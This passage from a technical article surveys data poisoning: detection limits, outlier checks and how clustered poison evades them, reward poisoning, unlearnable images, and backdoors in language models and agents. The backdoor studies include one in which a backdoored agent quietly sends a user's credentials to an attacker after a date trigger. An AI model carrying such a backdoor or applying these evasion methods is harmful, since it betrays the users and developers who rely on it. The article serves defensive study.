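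The mean is less useful if the attacker raises some readings and lowers others, for example to make a process look more variable than it is. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) studies a related problem in regression, testing whether any of p possible influences matters. A test based on sums of squares is close to optimal when at least about √p influences matter. Tests that examine each influence separately are optimal when at most about p^(1/4) matter, but both methods can be powerless for numbers in between. A version of higher criticism works for any number below √p.

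### Why the boundary is only a rough guide

These results hold as n goes to infinity, and only roughly at 10,000 readings. If the attacker raises 40 readings by 1.58, exactly at the boundary for the largest-value test, that test catches the attack only 13% of the time at a 5% false alarm rate.

The 50 changes of 2 are a clearer case. In the limit, the largest-value test should detect an attack of this kind, since its boundary for 50 readings is about 1.50, while the sum of squares should have no power because the attack is in the sparse regime. In the factory, the sum of squares does slightly better, catching the attack 41% of the time compared with 36% for the largest-value test.

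Donoho and Jin warn that the theory may be accurate only for enormous samples. *Detectability of nonparametric signals* (2017) shows that higher criticism has no power in the limit at the boundary itself. The formulas also assume that corruption shifts readings without changing their spread. Cai, Jeng and Jin, in *Optimal Detection of Heterogeneous and Heteroscedastic Mixtures*, derive a different boundary for cases where corruption also changes the spread.

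A learner with a particular data set can simulate clean data and candidate attacks of the relevant size, then measure how often a test detects the attacks, instead of relying on the limit. The boundary still helps show which test suits which kind of attack.

### Why a uniform shift needs a trusted reference

The mean test detected 10,000 changes of 0.04 because the learner knew that the clean mean was 0. A learner who doesn't know the clean mean can't detect the attack. Adding 0.04 to every reading turns draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 into draws from one with mean 0.04, which is also the distribution of clean data with that mean. The total variation distance between the shifted data and such clean data is 0, so the error rates of any test for telling them apart sum to at least 1. A test with a false alarm rate of at most 5% for every possible clean mean therefore flags the shifted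 data at most 5% of the time, even if the shift is 0.4 or 40.

Extreme readings, by contrast, can be judged against the other readings. A reading of 10 looks strange among thousands of readings near 0, whatever the exact mean. However, several outliers together can distort the learner's estimate of what is normal, an effect called masking.

Laurent, Marteau and Maugis-Rabusseau (2013), in *Non-asymptotic detection of two-component mixtures with unknown means*, study how detection changes when the learner doesn't know the clean mean. They count a shift of the whole dataset as clean and test whether the data are a mixture of two groups with different means. In the sparse regime, the detection boundary stays the same in the limit. In the dense regime, the condition for detection tightens from s < 1/2 − β to s < 1/4 − β/2, so the corrupted readings must move much further to be detectable.

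This is because only the spread of the data now contains evidence of the attack. If the attacker raises a fraction ε of the readings by c, the mean moves by εc but the variance rises by only ε(1 − ε)c². When c is small, this rise is much smaller than the shift in the mean because c is squared. At ε = 1, the variance doesn't rise at all.

In the factory, suppose the attacker raises half the readings by 0.2. The average moves by 0.1, which is ten standard errors, so a learner who knew the clean mean would almost certainly notice. The variance rises from 1 to 1.01, but its standard error is about 0.014, so a variance test with a 5% false alarm rate catches the attack only about 17% of the time. Even this test requires the learner to know the clean variance.

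Laurent and colleagues propose a test that works in both regimes. It measures the gap between the largest and smallest readings, then between the second largest and second smallest, the fourth largest and fourth smallest, and so on, doubling the rank each time. The test doesn't depend on the mean, because shifting the whole data set leaves every gap unchanged. In simulations with 1,000 readings, of which on average one was shifted by 6, it detected the mixture 61% of the time, compared with 24% for the variance test. With a shift of 8, its detection rate rose to 65%. No test could do much better, because about 37% of the simulated data sets contained no shifted reading.

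A trusted reference can be another sample instead of exact knowledge of the clean distribution. Donoho and Kipnis adapt higher criticism to compare two tables of counts, for example to decide whether two texts have the same author when a few unknown words differ slightly in frequency. But a reference sample has its own chance variation. If the factory's learner compares this year's 10,000 readings with 10,000 trustworthy ones from last year, the standard error of the difference is 0.014 instead of 0.01, and the probability of catching a uniform shift of 0.04 falls from 99% to 88%.

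Even a perfect record of last year wouldn't show whether a shift of four standard errors is poisoning or a real change in the parts, which is what the learner is looking for. To tell them apart, the learner needs reference measurements of the same parts, either from a second instrument outside the attacker's control or from a random audit that remeasures some of them, for example.

This limits what we can infer from general claims that harmful attacks are always detectable. Bai and colleagues prove that a strictly stealthy attacker can't degrade the controller's estimates at all, and that the possible damage rises as the attacker accepts a greater risk of detection. Their controller has an exact model of the machine and its noise, which serves as a trusted reference. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) similarly claims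 that attacks on training data are detectable if they work, under its definition of a poisoning attack. Any such result must depend on how an attack is defined and on what the learner can compare the data with. A uniform shift in the factory can do as much damage as the attacker likes, and a learner with only the shifted readings can't detect it.

### When the attacker can see the data first

So far the attacker has chosen which readings to change without considering their values. An attacker who can see the values first can produce the effect of a uniform shift with far fewer changes.

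This is because the total variation distance between two distributions of single readings is also the smallest fraction of readings that somebody must change to turn one distribution into the other. The distance between a standard normal distribution and the same distribution shifted by 0.04 is about 0.016. The attacker needs to alter only about 160 of the 10,000 readings, replacing readings typically about 1.25 below zero with readings about 1.25 above it. The average change is about 2.5, and the total is 400, the same as for 10,000 changes of 0.04.

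The two attacks produce exactly the same distribution of data. With a trusted mean, the learner catches either one 99% of the time. Without a reference for the mean, no test of the values can detect either. If the attacker instead picked 160 readings blindly and raised each by 2.5, the data would contain about 60 readings above 3 instead of the usual 13 or 14. This blind attack changes the same number of readings by the same total amount, so the attacker's advantage comes from seeing the data.

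An adaptive attacker sees the clean records before choosing the corruption, while an oblivious attacker must choose it beforehand. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) compares the two on records with d parts. The clean records either are standard normal in every part or have a mean vector of length at least α, and the attacker corrupts a fraction ε of them. The learner must decide whether the true mean is zero, which is a different task from detecting whether corruption has occurred.

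With clean data, the learner can measure the length of the average of the records and conclude that the mean isn't zero if this length is large enough. This takes a number of records proportional to √d/α², which is fewer than the d/α² needed to estimate the mean. But Canonne and colleagues point out that a single corrupted record can defeat the test, even after the learner has removed obvious outliers.

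For example, take 1,000 records with 10,000 parts each and a true mean of zero. A typical record has length 100. The attacker's record has the same length, so a length check can't detect it. The sum of the other records has a length of about 3,160 and points in a random direction. If the attacker's record points in the same direction, it raises the squared length of the total by about 632,000, which is about 4.5 standard deviations. The learner wrongly concludes that the mean isn't zero. This only works if the attacker has seen the other records, because a direction chosen in advance would almost certainly be nearly perpendicular to their sum.

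Shyam Narayanan's more robust test looks for a large subset of the records in which no small group has an unusually long sum or is too closely aligned with the rest. It then measures the length of the whole subset's sum. This test would exclude the record in the example, but the attacker can still spread a weaker alignment over many records. Against an adaptive attacker, the number of records needed is the larger of √d/α² and dε²/α⁴, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and no test can work with fewer.

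Canonne and colleagues prove that an oblivious attacker is weaker than an adaptive one. Suppose each record has a million parts, α is 0.1 and the attacker corrupts 1% of the records. Their formulas, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, imply that the learner needs about 100,000 records with no corruption, 215,000 against an oblivious attacker and 1,000,000 against an adaptive one. The difference remains even if the attacker can only add records, so it doesn't come from an adaptive attacker's freedom to remove awkward ones.

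Their test against oblivious attackers combines two measurements for much the same reason that the factory's learner needs several tests. An oblivious attacker who knows the direction of the true mean can add records pointing the other way, which shortens the sum and hides the mean. But those records lie unusually far along that direction, so they increase the variance there. The learner first filters out records that would make either measurement unreliable, then checks the length of the sum and the variance along it.

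If ε is larger than α, up to constant factors, no number of records is enough, because the attacker can make the two hypotheses look the same. In the factory, where each record has only one part, an attacker who sees the readings and alters about 1% of them can imitate a shift of 0.025 exactly, whether there are 10,000 readings or 10 million.

Canonne and colleagues suggest that keeping training data secret could be a partial defence against poisoning, since it would force an attacker to be oblivious. The benefit may be hard to obtain in practice, because their better test for oblivious attackers includes a filtering step too slow to run on large data sets. They also prove that a broad class of efficient tests, called low-degree algorithms, needs about as many records against an oblivious attacker as against an adaptive one. If that holds for all efficient tests, secrecy wouldn't reduce the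 amount of data a learner with ordinary computing resources needs for this problem.

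## Caps on each point: what outlier checks enforce and what they miss

Before training, an outlier check removes records that lie too far from the others or that the model fits too badly. A corrupted record can then influence the model only if it lies inside the region the check allows, so the learner in effect imposes a per-point cap on the attacker.

Suppose the factory's learner discards every reading further than 3 from zero. With clean data, this removes about 27 good readings out of 10,000. The largest-value test needed a higher threshold, 4.41, because it rejects the whole batch if a single reading exceeds the threshold, whereas this check discards only the outlying readings. Every remaining reading is within 3 of zero, so an attacker who adds k readings can shift the sum by at most 3k.

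The rule limits a reading's final value, not how far it has moved. An attacker who can overwrite readings could raise one from −2.5 to 2.5, a change of 5, and it would still pass the check. For readings that would have passed anyway, the largest change that passes is 6, twice the radius. Only an attacker who can see the readings and pick very low ones gets close to that limit.

### Why a count budget needs a cap

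Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, study a learner who wants to know which of many features influence an outcome. The learner uses Lasso, a form of linear regression that gives most unhelpful features a weight of exactly zero. The attacker may add k records, each of size at most 1. Without the size limit, they explain, a single record could have the same effect as a large data set.

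Suppose the learner fits a line through the origin by minimizing squared error. If the attacker multiplies all of a record's inputs and its outcome by 10, every model's error on that record also grows by a factor of 10, and the squared error by a factor of 100. The enlarged record then has the same effect on the fit as 100 copies of the original, but it counts as only one record under a count budget. The learner can cap each record's size by clipping, which shrinks any oversized record to the permitted size before training.

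The cap also forces the attacker to choose a target. With thousands of irrelevant features, one will often correlate with the outcome by chance in a particular sample, and a few added records are enough to make Lasso select it. An attacker who sees the data can find that feature, but an oblivious attacker has to guess. The cap limits each record's size, so no single record can provide strong false evidence for every feature at once.

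Deng and colleagues prove that for any count budget and any two success probabilities, there is a problem in which an attacker who sees the data reaches the higher probability but no oblivious attacker exceeds the lower one. In their experiment with 187 smokers and 19,993 genes, even an attacker who had seen half the records couldn't identify the most vulnerable gene. With images of handwritten digits, which are less noisy, seeing a smaller share of the data was enough to help.

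### Masking

The factory's learner could use a radius of 3 because the clean mean and standard deviation were known. Without a trusted reference, the learner must estimate both from the readings the attacker has altered. A common rule removes any reading whose z-score, its distance from the average in standard deviations, is above 3.

Suppose the attacker replaces a fraction e of the readings, chosen without regard to their values, with the same distant value D. The other readings still have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so for the data as a whole:

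- average = eD
- variance = (1 − e) + e(1 − e)D²
- z-score of a corrupted reading = (1 − e)D / √((1 − e) + e(1 − e)D²)

As D grows, the first term of the variance becomes negligible, D cancels, and the z-score approaches √((1 − e)/e) from below. With 1% of the readings corrupted, this limit is about 9.9, so the rule easily catches distant readings. With 10% corrupted, such as one bad reading in a batch of ten, the limit is exactly 3. The rule then never fires, however far away the attacker puts the bad readings, because they inflate the standard deviation as fast as they move away from the average.

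Below 10%, the rule still works but allows larger values as the corrupted fraction e grows. Setting the z-score equal to 3 and solving for D gives 3/√(1 − 10e), so the learner's cap depends on how many readings the attacker has corrupted.

The usual fix replaces the average with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation. To calculate this deviation, the learner takes the median of the readings' distances from their median and multiplies it by about 1.48, so that it matches the standard deviation for normal data. A distant reading counts only as one value above or below each median, so moving it even farther away changes neither.

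The table shows the largest value that passes each version of the rule, and how far the attacker can raise the average by setting every corrupted reading to that value.

| Corrupted readings | Largest value, average and standard deviation | Shift in the average | Largest value, median and median absolute deviation | Shift in the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3.2 | 0.03 | 3.0 | 0.03 |
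| 5% | 4.2 | 0.21 | 3.3 | 0.16 |
| 9% | 9.5 | 0.85 | 3.5 | 0.32 |
| 10% | no limit | no limit | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 40% | no limit | no limit | 9.6 | 3.8 |

The repaired rule imposes some cap as long as fewer than half the readings are corrupt. If more than half are corrupt, the middle value is one of the attacker's, and the rule may discard the clean readings instead.

But restoring the cap doesn't protect the average. With 10% of the readings at 3.6, the average still moves by 0.36, or 36 times its chance variation. The learner would do better to report the median, which this attack moves by only 0.14. A histogram would also help, since a thousand readings at the same value stand out even if no single reading has a high z-score.

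### Trimmed regression

In regression, a record can have ordinary values and still lie far from the fitted line, so checks often use the residual, the gap between a record's actual outcome and the model's prediction. Masking occurs here too, because poisoned records pull the line towards themselves, which shrinks their residuals.

In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues tested attacks on linear regression using health, loan and house-price data. They rescaled every value to lie between 0 and 1 and required the poisoned records to stay in that range, so the attacker had a cap on each value as well as a count budget. In a case study on warfarin, a blood thinner, their strongest kind of attack changed the recommended dose for 75% of patients by an average of 93%. Older robust methods, designed for accidental errors, performed poorly against poisoned records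 that resembled the real ones.

Their defence, TRIM, first fits a model to all the records. It then keeps the n records with the smallest residuals, where n is the number of clean records, and fits a new model to those. It repeats these two steps until the fit stops improving. The learner has to know n, or equivalently the attacker's count budget.

Trimming should work because it limits the error on the clean records it keeps. Suppose there are n clean records and αn poisoned ones, and the learner finds the n records and the model that together give the lowest total squared error. That total can't exceed the error from fitting a model to the n clean records, since the learner could have chosen those. At most αn of the chosen records are poisoned, so at least (1 − α)n are clean. Even if all the error falls on these clean records, their average squared error is at most 1/(1 − α) times what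 it would have been without the attack. If α is 20%, this factor is 1.25.

The guarantee has two gaps. First, TRIM isn't certain to find the best combination, because it improves one step at a time and can stop at a worse one. In the experiments, the error stayed below 1.46 times the clean error when α was 12%, but it reached 2.39 times on one data set when α was 20%, well above the guaranteed limit of 1.25. Second, the bound covers only some of the clean records. With α at 20%, the errors on the remaining fifth could be any size. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the covered records should be representative of the rest, but an attacker can influence which records the model leaves out.

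Even so, TRIM did much better than the alternatives. With TRIM, the attacks raised squared error by a median of 6.1% across all models and data sets, although a fifth of them raised it by more than 27%. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, since a bug in the original code had made TRIM look better than it was.

### Certifying a check, then breaking one

In 2017, Jacob Steinhardt, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang found a way to calculate, for a given data set, the most harm any attack could do to a learner that uses an outlier check. Their method applies to linear classifiers and starts from the loss, which measures how badly a model fits a record.

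The learner picks the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned records together. Consider any other model, fixed in advance. Whatever the poison, the learner's model has a total loss no higher than that fixed model's. Per clean record, the fixed model's total is at most

average loss on the clean data + ε × largest loss on any point the check allows,

where ε is the number of poisoned records divided by the number of clean ones. If some model does well on the clean data and isn't badly wrong about any permitted point, then no attack within the budget can do much damage. The second term multiplies the attacker's count by a cap, much as k × c limited the total change in the factory, but it measures the cap in loss instead of distance. The bound concerns the clean training data, so it carries over to new cases only if they resemble the training set. It also treats the permitted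 region as fixed, although in practice the learner has to estimate it from poisoned data.

The calculation certified a combination of two checks on the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s and, to a lesser extent, dogs from fish. One check limits a record's distance from the average of its class. The other, called the slab, limits that distance as measured along the line joining the two class averages. The calculation gave no useful guarantee for the Enron e-mails, which are used to train spam filters, or for the IMDB film reviews. The method couldn't rule out damaging attacks on these two collections, but it didn't prove that any existed.

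The same three researchers then found such attacks in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). They allowed the attacker to add 3% poisoned records, about 124 for the 4,137 Enron e-mails. The learner ran one of five checks and discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class. Error on new e-mails rose from 3% to 24%, and on film reviews from 12% to 29%. Although the learner discarded more records than the attacker had added, it missed most of the poisoned ones.

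Earlier attacks had failed against these checks because nobody had designed them to pass. The new ones kept poisoned records inside the permitted region and placed them close together, so that each had neighbours that made it look normal. In principle, concentrating the poison did not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues prove that, for the kinds of classifier they studied, copies of two distinct points, one in each class, can usually do whatever a more varied set of the same size could.

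### Which checks held up better

The five checks contributed very unequally:

| What the check removes | Contribution in the experiments |
| --- | --- |
| Records far from their class average | Essential, since without it the damage has no limit |
| Records far along the line between the class averages (slab) | Lowered the error by a few percentage points |
| Records with a high loss | Lowered the error on Enron by a few percentage points |
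| Records far from their nearest neighbours | Almost none |
| Records outside the main directions of variation | Almost none |

A class average depends on thousands of records, so a small group of poisoned records inside the permitted radius can't move it far. Distance to the nearest neighbours depends on only a handful of records, which the attacker can supply. The main directions of variation also shift to fit the poison if enough of it is clustered together.

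The average was the weak part of the rule in the masking example but not here, because the poisoned fraction here is smaller. At 3%, the formula 3/√(1 − 10e) gives a cap of about 3.6, not far above the intended 3. With ten times as much poison, the averages fail here too. In an earlier attack on the 1s and 7s with ε at 30%, Steinhardt and his colleagues placed poison to move the class averages and make the slab check useless, and raised the error by 39 percentage points.

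The number of features is one likely reason the distance check protected the digits but not the e-mails. In the factory, a clean reading typically lies about 1 from the centre, and a radius of 3 includes almost all of them. A record with d independent standard normal parts typically lies about √d from the centre, because small deviations in every part add up. The learner must set the radius at least that large to keep the clean records, and an attacker can then use the whole distance in a single direction.

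The Enron e-mails have 5,116 features, and √5,116 is about 72. Normally distributed records rarely lie more than 3 standard deviations from the centre in any given direction, but a poisoned record could lie 72 away and pass the outlier check. If 3% of the records did this, the average would move by about 2 standard deviations in that direction, compared with 0.09 in the factory example. Word counts are not normally distributed, so this is only an illustration. Koh and colleagues also treat the number of features, and how clearly the classes separate, as possible explanations. The dog and fish images have 2,048 features, yet the error on them rose only from 1% to 8%.

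The loss check became much more useful when the attacker was wrong about how the learner would train the model. Poisoned records pass this check only if the final model fits them well, so the attacker has to predict that model. When the learner used a different loss function than the attacker expected, or stopped training early, the check removed much of the damage. The distance-based checks don't depend on the trained model, and their results hardly changed.

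A heavier penalty on the model's weights did not reliably help. Such a penalty gives some protection against a small total budget, but these attackers had a large radius available. A heavily penalised model is less flexible, so it is less able to fit both the poison and the clean data, and may lose accuracy on the clean data.

Work on robust estimation has since replaced the single radius with checks for many records pulling in the same direction. In a method from Diakonikolas and colleagues, the learner repeatedly removes records with an unusual pull on the model and retrains. This addresses the weakness of a radius in many dimensions, but it still checks individual records. The Enron result also shows that success against older attacks is weak evidence of success against an attacker who knows the check. By 2026, researchers were also designing regression attacks with stealth as an explicit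 goal.

### A cap below which an attack is impossible

In the cases above, a smaller cap reduces the damage, but when the learner chooses between actions, a small enough cap can prevent the attack altogether, even if the attacker corrupts every point. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for a program that learns by trial and error from rewards.

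The program, called an agent, uses Q-learning. It estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each situation, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. In this total, the weight of a reward shrinks by a discount factor γ with each step of delay. The attacker may change the reward at every step by at most Δ.

If the attacker raised every reward by Δ forever, the discounted total would rise by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which equals Δ/(1 − γ). In the long run, no attack can move any estimate further than this. To make the agent prefer a worse action, the attacker can lower the estimate for the best action and raise the estimate for the other, closing a gap of at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). The agent therefore learns the right behaviour despite the attack if, in every situation,

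Δ < (1 − γ) × (gap between the best and second-best action) / 2.

Their example has five positions in a row. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the right-hand end gives a reward of 1. The attacker wants the agent to keep walking into the wall at the left-hand end. If the cap on the change to each reward is below 0.0069, this attack must fail, and if it is above 0.132, the attack can succeed. The theorems don't determine whether it can succeed for caps between those values.

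The guarantee is only that the agent will eventually be right, with no limit on how long that takes. It also assumes that the agent keeps trying every action and gradually makes smaller updates. Above the upper threshold, an attack that ignores what the agent has learned so far may need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of situations. An attacker who watches the agent's estimates can be much faster, but may need a larger cap and can target only a few situations. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good and bad actions differ by a wide margin.

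The factory has no such threshold if the learner reports the average, because a cap of c on each reading always lets the attacker move the average by c. But suppose the learner stops production only if the average exceeds 0.5, and the clean average is 0.1. Then any cap below 0.4 protects the decision, even if the attacker alters all 10,000 readings.

### Tiny changes to every image

A small cap protects image classifiers much less, because an image consists of so many numbers. If an image has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.03, a score that adds some of these numbers and subtracts the others can move by as much as 92. Random changes of 0.03 up or down would typically move it by less than 2, because they mostly cancel out, while the attacker's changes all push the score the same way.

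Several research groups have used this to alter every picture in a training set while leaving the labels correct. The cap on changes to each image is tiny, and the poisoned fraction is 100%. A model trained on the altered pictures performs badly on clean ones, which makes this an availability attack. The attacker may be the owner of the photographs, trying to make them useless to a company that collects them without permission, so researchers also call such pictures "unlearnable examples".

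In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked why several different methods of making these changes all worked. They gave each change the label of its picture, then fitted a linear model, which can only draw straight boundaries between classes, to the changes without the pictures. The model classified every change correctly in four of the five sets, and 91.5% of them in the fifth. The same kind of model classified only 49.9% of the clean pictures correctly.

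The changes therefore contain a simple pattern for each class, and a neural network can learn to recognise it instead of learning what is in the picture. The network then classifies clean pictures poorly because they don't contain the pattern. Simple patterns might accompany the attacks without causing their success, so Yu and colleagues generated artificial patterns with the same property and no other optimisation. They found these as damaging as the existing attacks. Generating them for ImageNet, a large image collection, took seconds instead of dozens of hours.

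*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) builds on this result, designing its changes using only linear classifiers. It also repeats an earlier finding that ordinary adversarial examples, pictures altered to fool a finished model, fail to mislead networks during training. Yu and colleagues, however, count some versions of these examples among the powerful attacks, so the method of making the changes seems to matter.

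An outlier check on single pictures is unlikely to help, because every picture has changed by a similar small amount. But the attack differs from the factory's uniform shift, which left the shape of the data intact. Adding the same change to every picture would give the network no shortcut, so the changes have to vary with the label. A learner without a trusted reference could look for this relationship between pictures and labels, perhaps by checking whether a linear model fits the training pictures suspiciously well. The experiment on the changes alone doesn't establish that this would work, since a learner without the originals can't separate the changes from the pictures. A learner with even a modest set of clean pictures has an easier test, because the trained model does well on the altered set and badly on the clean one. Detection doesn't matter to an owner who only wanted the photographs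 to be useless.

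## How many corrupted points an attack needs, and when the number gives it away

An owner who makes photographs unlearnable can alter every picture, but most poisoners can reach only a small part of the training data. They need to know how many records an attack takes and whether that number grows with the data set. An attack that needs 1% of the data gets harder as the training set grows, since it takes a million corrupted records in a set of a hundred million. Collecting more data gives no protection against an attack that needs 250 records regardless of the set's size, and may give the attacker more places to insert them.

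### Language models of different sizes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on backdoors in language models. These models first learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Larger models usually train on more text, about 20 tokens per parameter (an adjustable number in the model). Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed fraction of the text, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount for a large model.

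Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. They counted it as working if perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, rose by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

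Larger models also learn more from each example, so the growth in model size could have hidden the effect of diluting the poison. Two other sets of runs help separate these effects. In one, the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models trained on half or double the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. The other used only Llama 3.1 8B and fine-tuned it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The poison taught the model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000, but the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data.

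Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the Llama results in which the number of poisoned examples needed depends only weakly on the amount of clean data. Under this formula, a 50% attack success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 20 in a set of 100,000. They warn that slightly different data could have led to a different formula, so it would be unwise to extrapolate this one to billions of documents.

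The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on how the learner trains. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to switch languages after a trigger, the number needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20 as they raised the learning rate 16-fold. The learning rate sets the size of each update to the model's parameters. The model makes one update after each batch of examples, and attacks needed more poison when a large share of a batch was poisoned. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, so many poisoned examples in one batch are partly wasted.

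### A backdoor that needed at least 750 examples

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) backdoored an agent, a language model that can run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor makes the agent send the user's credentials to an attacker once the date reaches a chosen year, without mentioning this in its reply. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of requests containing the trigger.

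No backdoor installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when poison made up 49% of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the count matters and the fraction doesn't, partly because of how the runs look when grouped by fraction:

| Poisoned fraction | Runs in which the backdoor installed |
| --- | --- |
| 0–15% | 0 of 18 |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 |
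| 25–35% | 22 of 48 |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 |
| 65–100% | 4 of 4 |

They point to the fall in installation from 46% of runs to 35% once the poisoned fraction passes 35%. But with only 17 runs in the smaller group, a fall of that size could easily be chance, and in the rest of the table installation becomes more common as the fraction rises. Runs with more poison tend to have a higher count and a higher fraction, so grouping them this way can't separate the two. The threshold of 750 is better evidence, since it held even with the smallest amount of clean data.

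Above the threshold, the attack's success depended heavily on the random seed. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, identical except for the seed, had success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses were within 0.007 of one another, so a learner couldn't have used the loss to tell which runs had installed the backdoor.

The balance between clean and poisoned examples affected stealth. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. With just 795 clean examples, the median installed backdoor fired on 94% of requests without the trigger. A learner could notice this from the agent's behavior without knowing the trigger. An attacker who adds more poison to make installation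 more likely may therefore also make the backdoor obvious, unless there is enough clean data to teach the model when to behave normally.

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. At a very high temperature, even the models with well-hidden backdoors issued the malicious command in 2–4% of ordinary conversations, while a model trained only on the clean examples never did so in 12,000 trials. The researchers searched for a command they already knew, so a real learner would also need a way to recognise an unfamiliar command as malicious.

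### Backdoors that must survive later training

The number of examples needed to create a backdoor may be smaller than the number needed to make it last. Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish during and just after pretraining, but developers usually train a model further before releasing it. In the researchers' follow-up experiments, training on about 100 examples of the correct behaviour cut the success rate of a language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 to below 30%. Similar training almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, an open research model. The researchers don't claim to have shown an attack that survives realistic further training.

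Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a complete sequence. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then put each model through three stages of clean training that turned it into an agent. The backdoor should make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. For each test request they let the agent try 32 times, and counted a success if it issued the command at least once. These are the results after the last stage for a 4-billion-parameter model, with a trigger that doesn't occur in ordinary text:

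| Poisoned share of the text | Poisoned documents | Success within 32 attempts | Success per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

At the two lower doses the effect nearly disappeared, though the agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger. Each row comes from a single run, and Hu and colleagues attribute the slightly better result at the lowest dose to noise. The first row exaggerates the drop because it shows the best of three runs at that dose, which averaged 10.5%. In five further runs with 250 documents, covering three model sizes and two kinds of trigger, no backdoor worked.

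These results don't directly contradict the finding that 250 documents are enough. Hu and colleagues' documents average about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 for Souly and colleagues' documents, so the run with 2,500 documents is the closer match in total text. The behaviour is also harder to learn, since the agent must reproduce one exact command in unfamiliar situations, while the earlier models only had to produce nonsense.

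The models given less poison may never have learned the backdoor properly, or the first stage of clean training may have erased it. It isn't clear which, because straight after pretraining the models can't yet follow the conversation format used in the test, so even those given the highest dose scored only 0.2%. After the first stage of clean training, the models given the highest dose scored 22.5%, and those given the two lower doses scored 0.8% and 0.6%. The other two stages changed little.

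In the same experiments, 50,000 poisoned documents gave a success rate of 20.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. The extra clean text may have diluted the poison, which would suggest that the fraction of poisoned documents matters more than the count. But there was only one run at each size, and the three runs at the 0.1% dose, which differed only in their seed, ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, so the difference between the two models could also come from the seed.

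The type of trigger made a larger difference. When the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path that could appear in the user's own request, poisoning 0.1% of the text gave a 92.7% success rate. Any claim about how many documents an attack needs must therefore specify the behaviour, the trigger, the training that follows and how often the attack has to work.

### When clean data strengthen an attack

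So far, clean data have either weakened the poison or made little difference to whether the model learns the backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which an attack works only with enough clean data.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told a language model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers. This produced 5,000 poisoned examples, each with a particular user name in the request and only numbers in the answer. Earlier research had found that a model can pick up another model's habits from apparently unrelated output like this if the two start from the same parameters. But a second copy of the model fine-tuned on the 5,000 lists never answered ordinary questions in German. After they added 100,000 similar lists, made without the instruction and with other names or none, the model answered in German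 72% of the time when a question included the chosen name. It continued to answer in English otherwise.

Longer training doesn't explain the change. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean ones gave a success rate of at most 4%. In sets of 30,000 examples, the success rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and was 0% when all were.

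Their explanation is that the poisoned data leave the cause of the German answers ambiguous. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name), so the model can associate German with either. Training favours small changes to the model, and associating German with the task takes a smaller change because the task makes up much more of the text. Ordinary questions contain no number list, so the model doesn't answer them in German. The clean examples show the same task without German, so the name becomes the better explanation for the German answers.

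They express this as a simple regression with a penalty on large coefficients. If there are p poisoned and m clean examples, the fraction of the trait that the model displays when it sees the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qm)).

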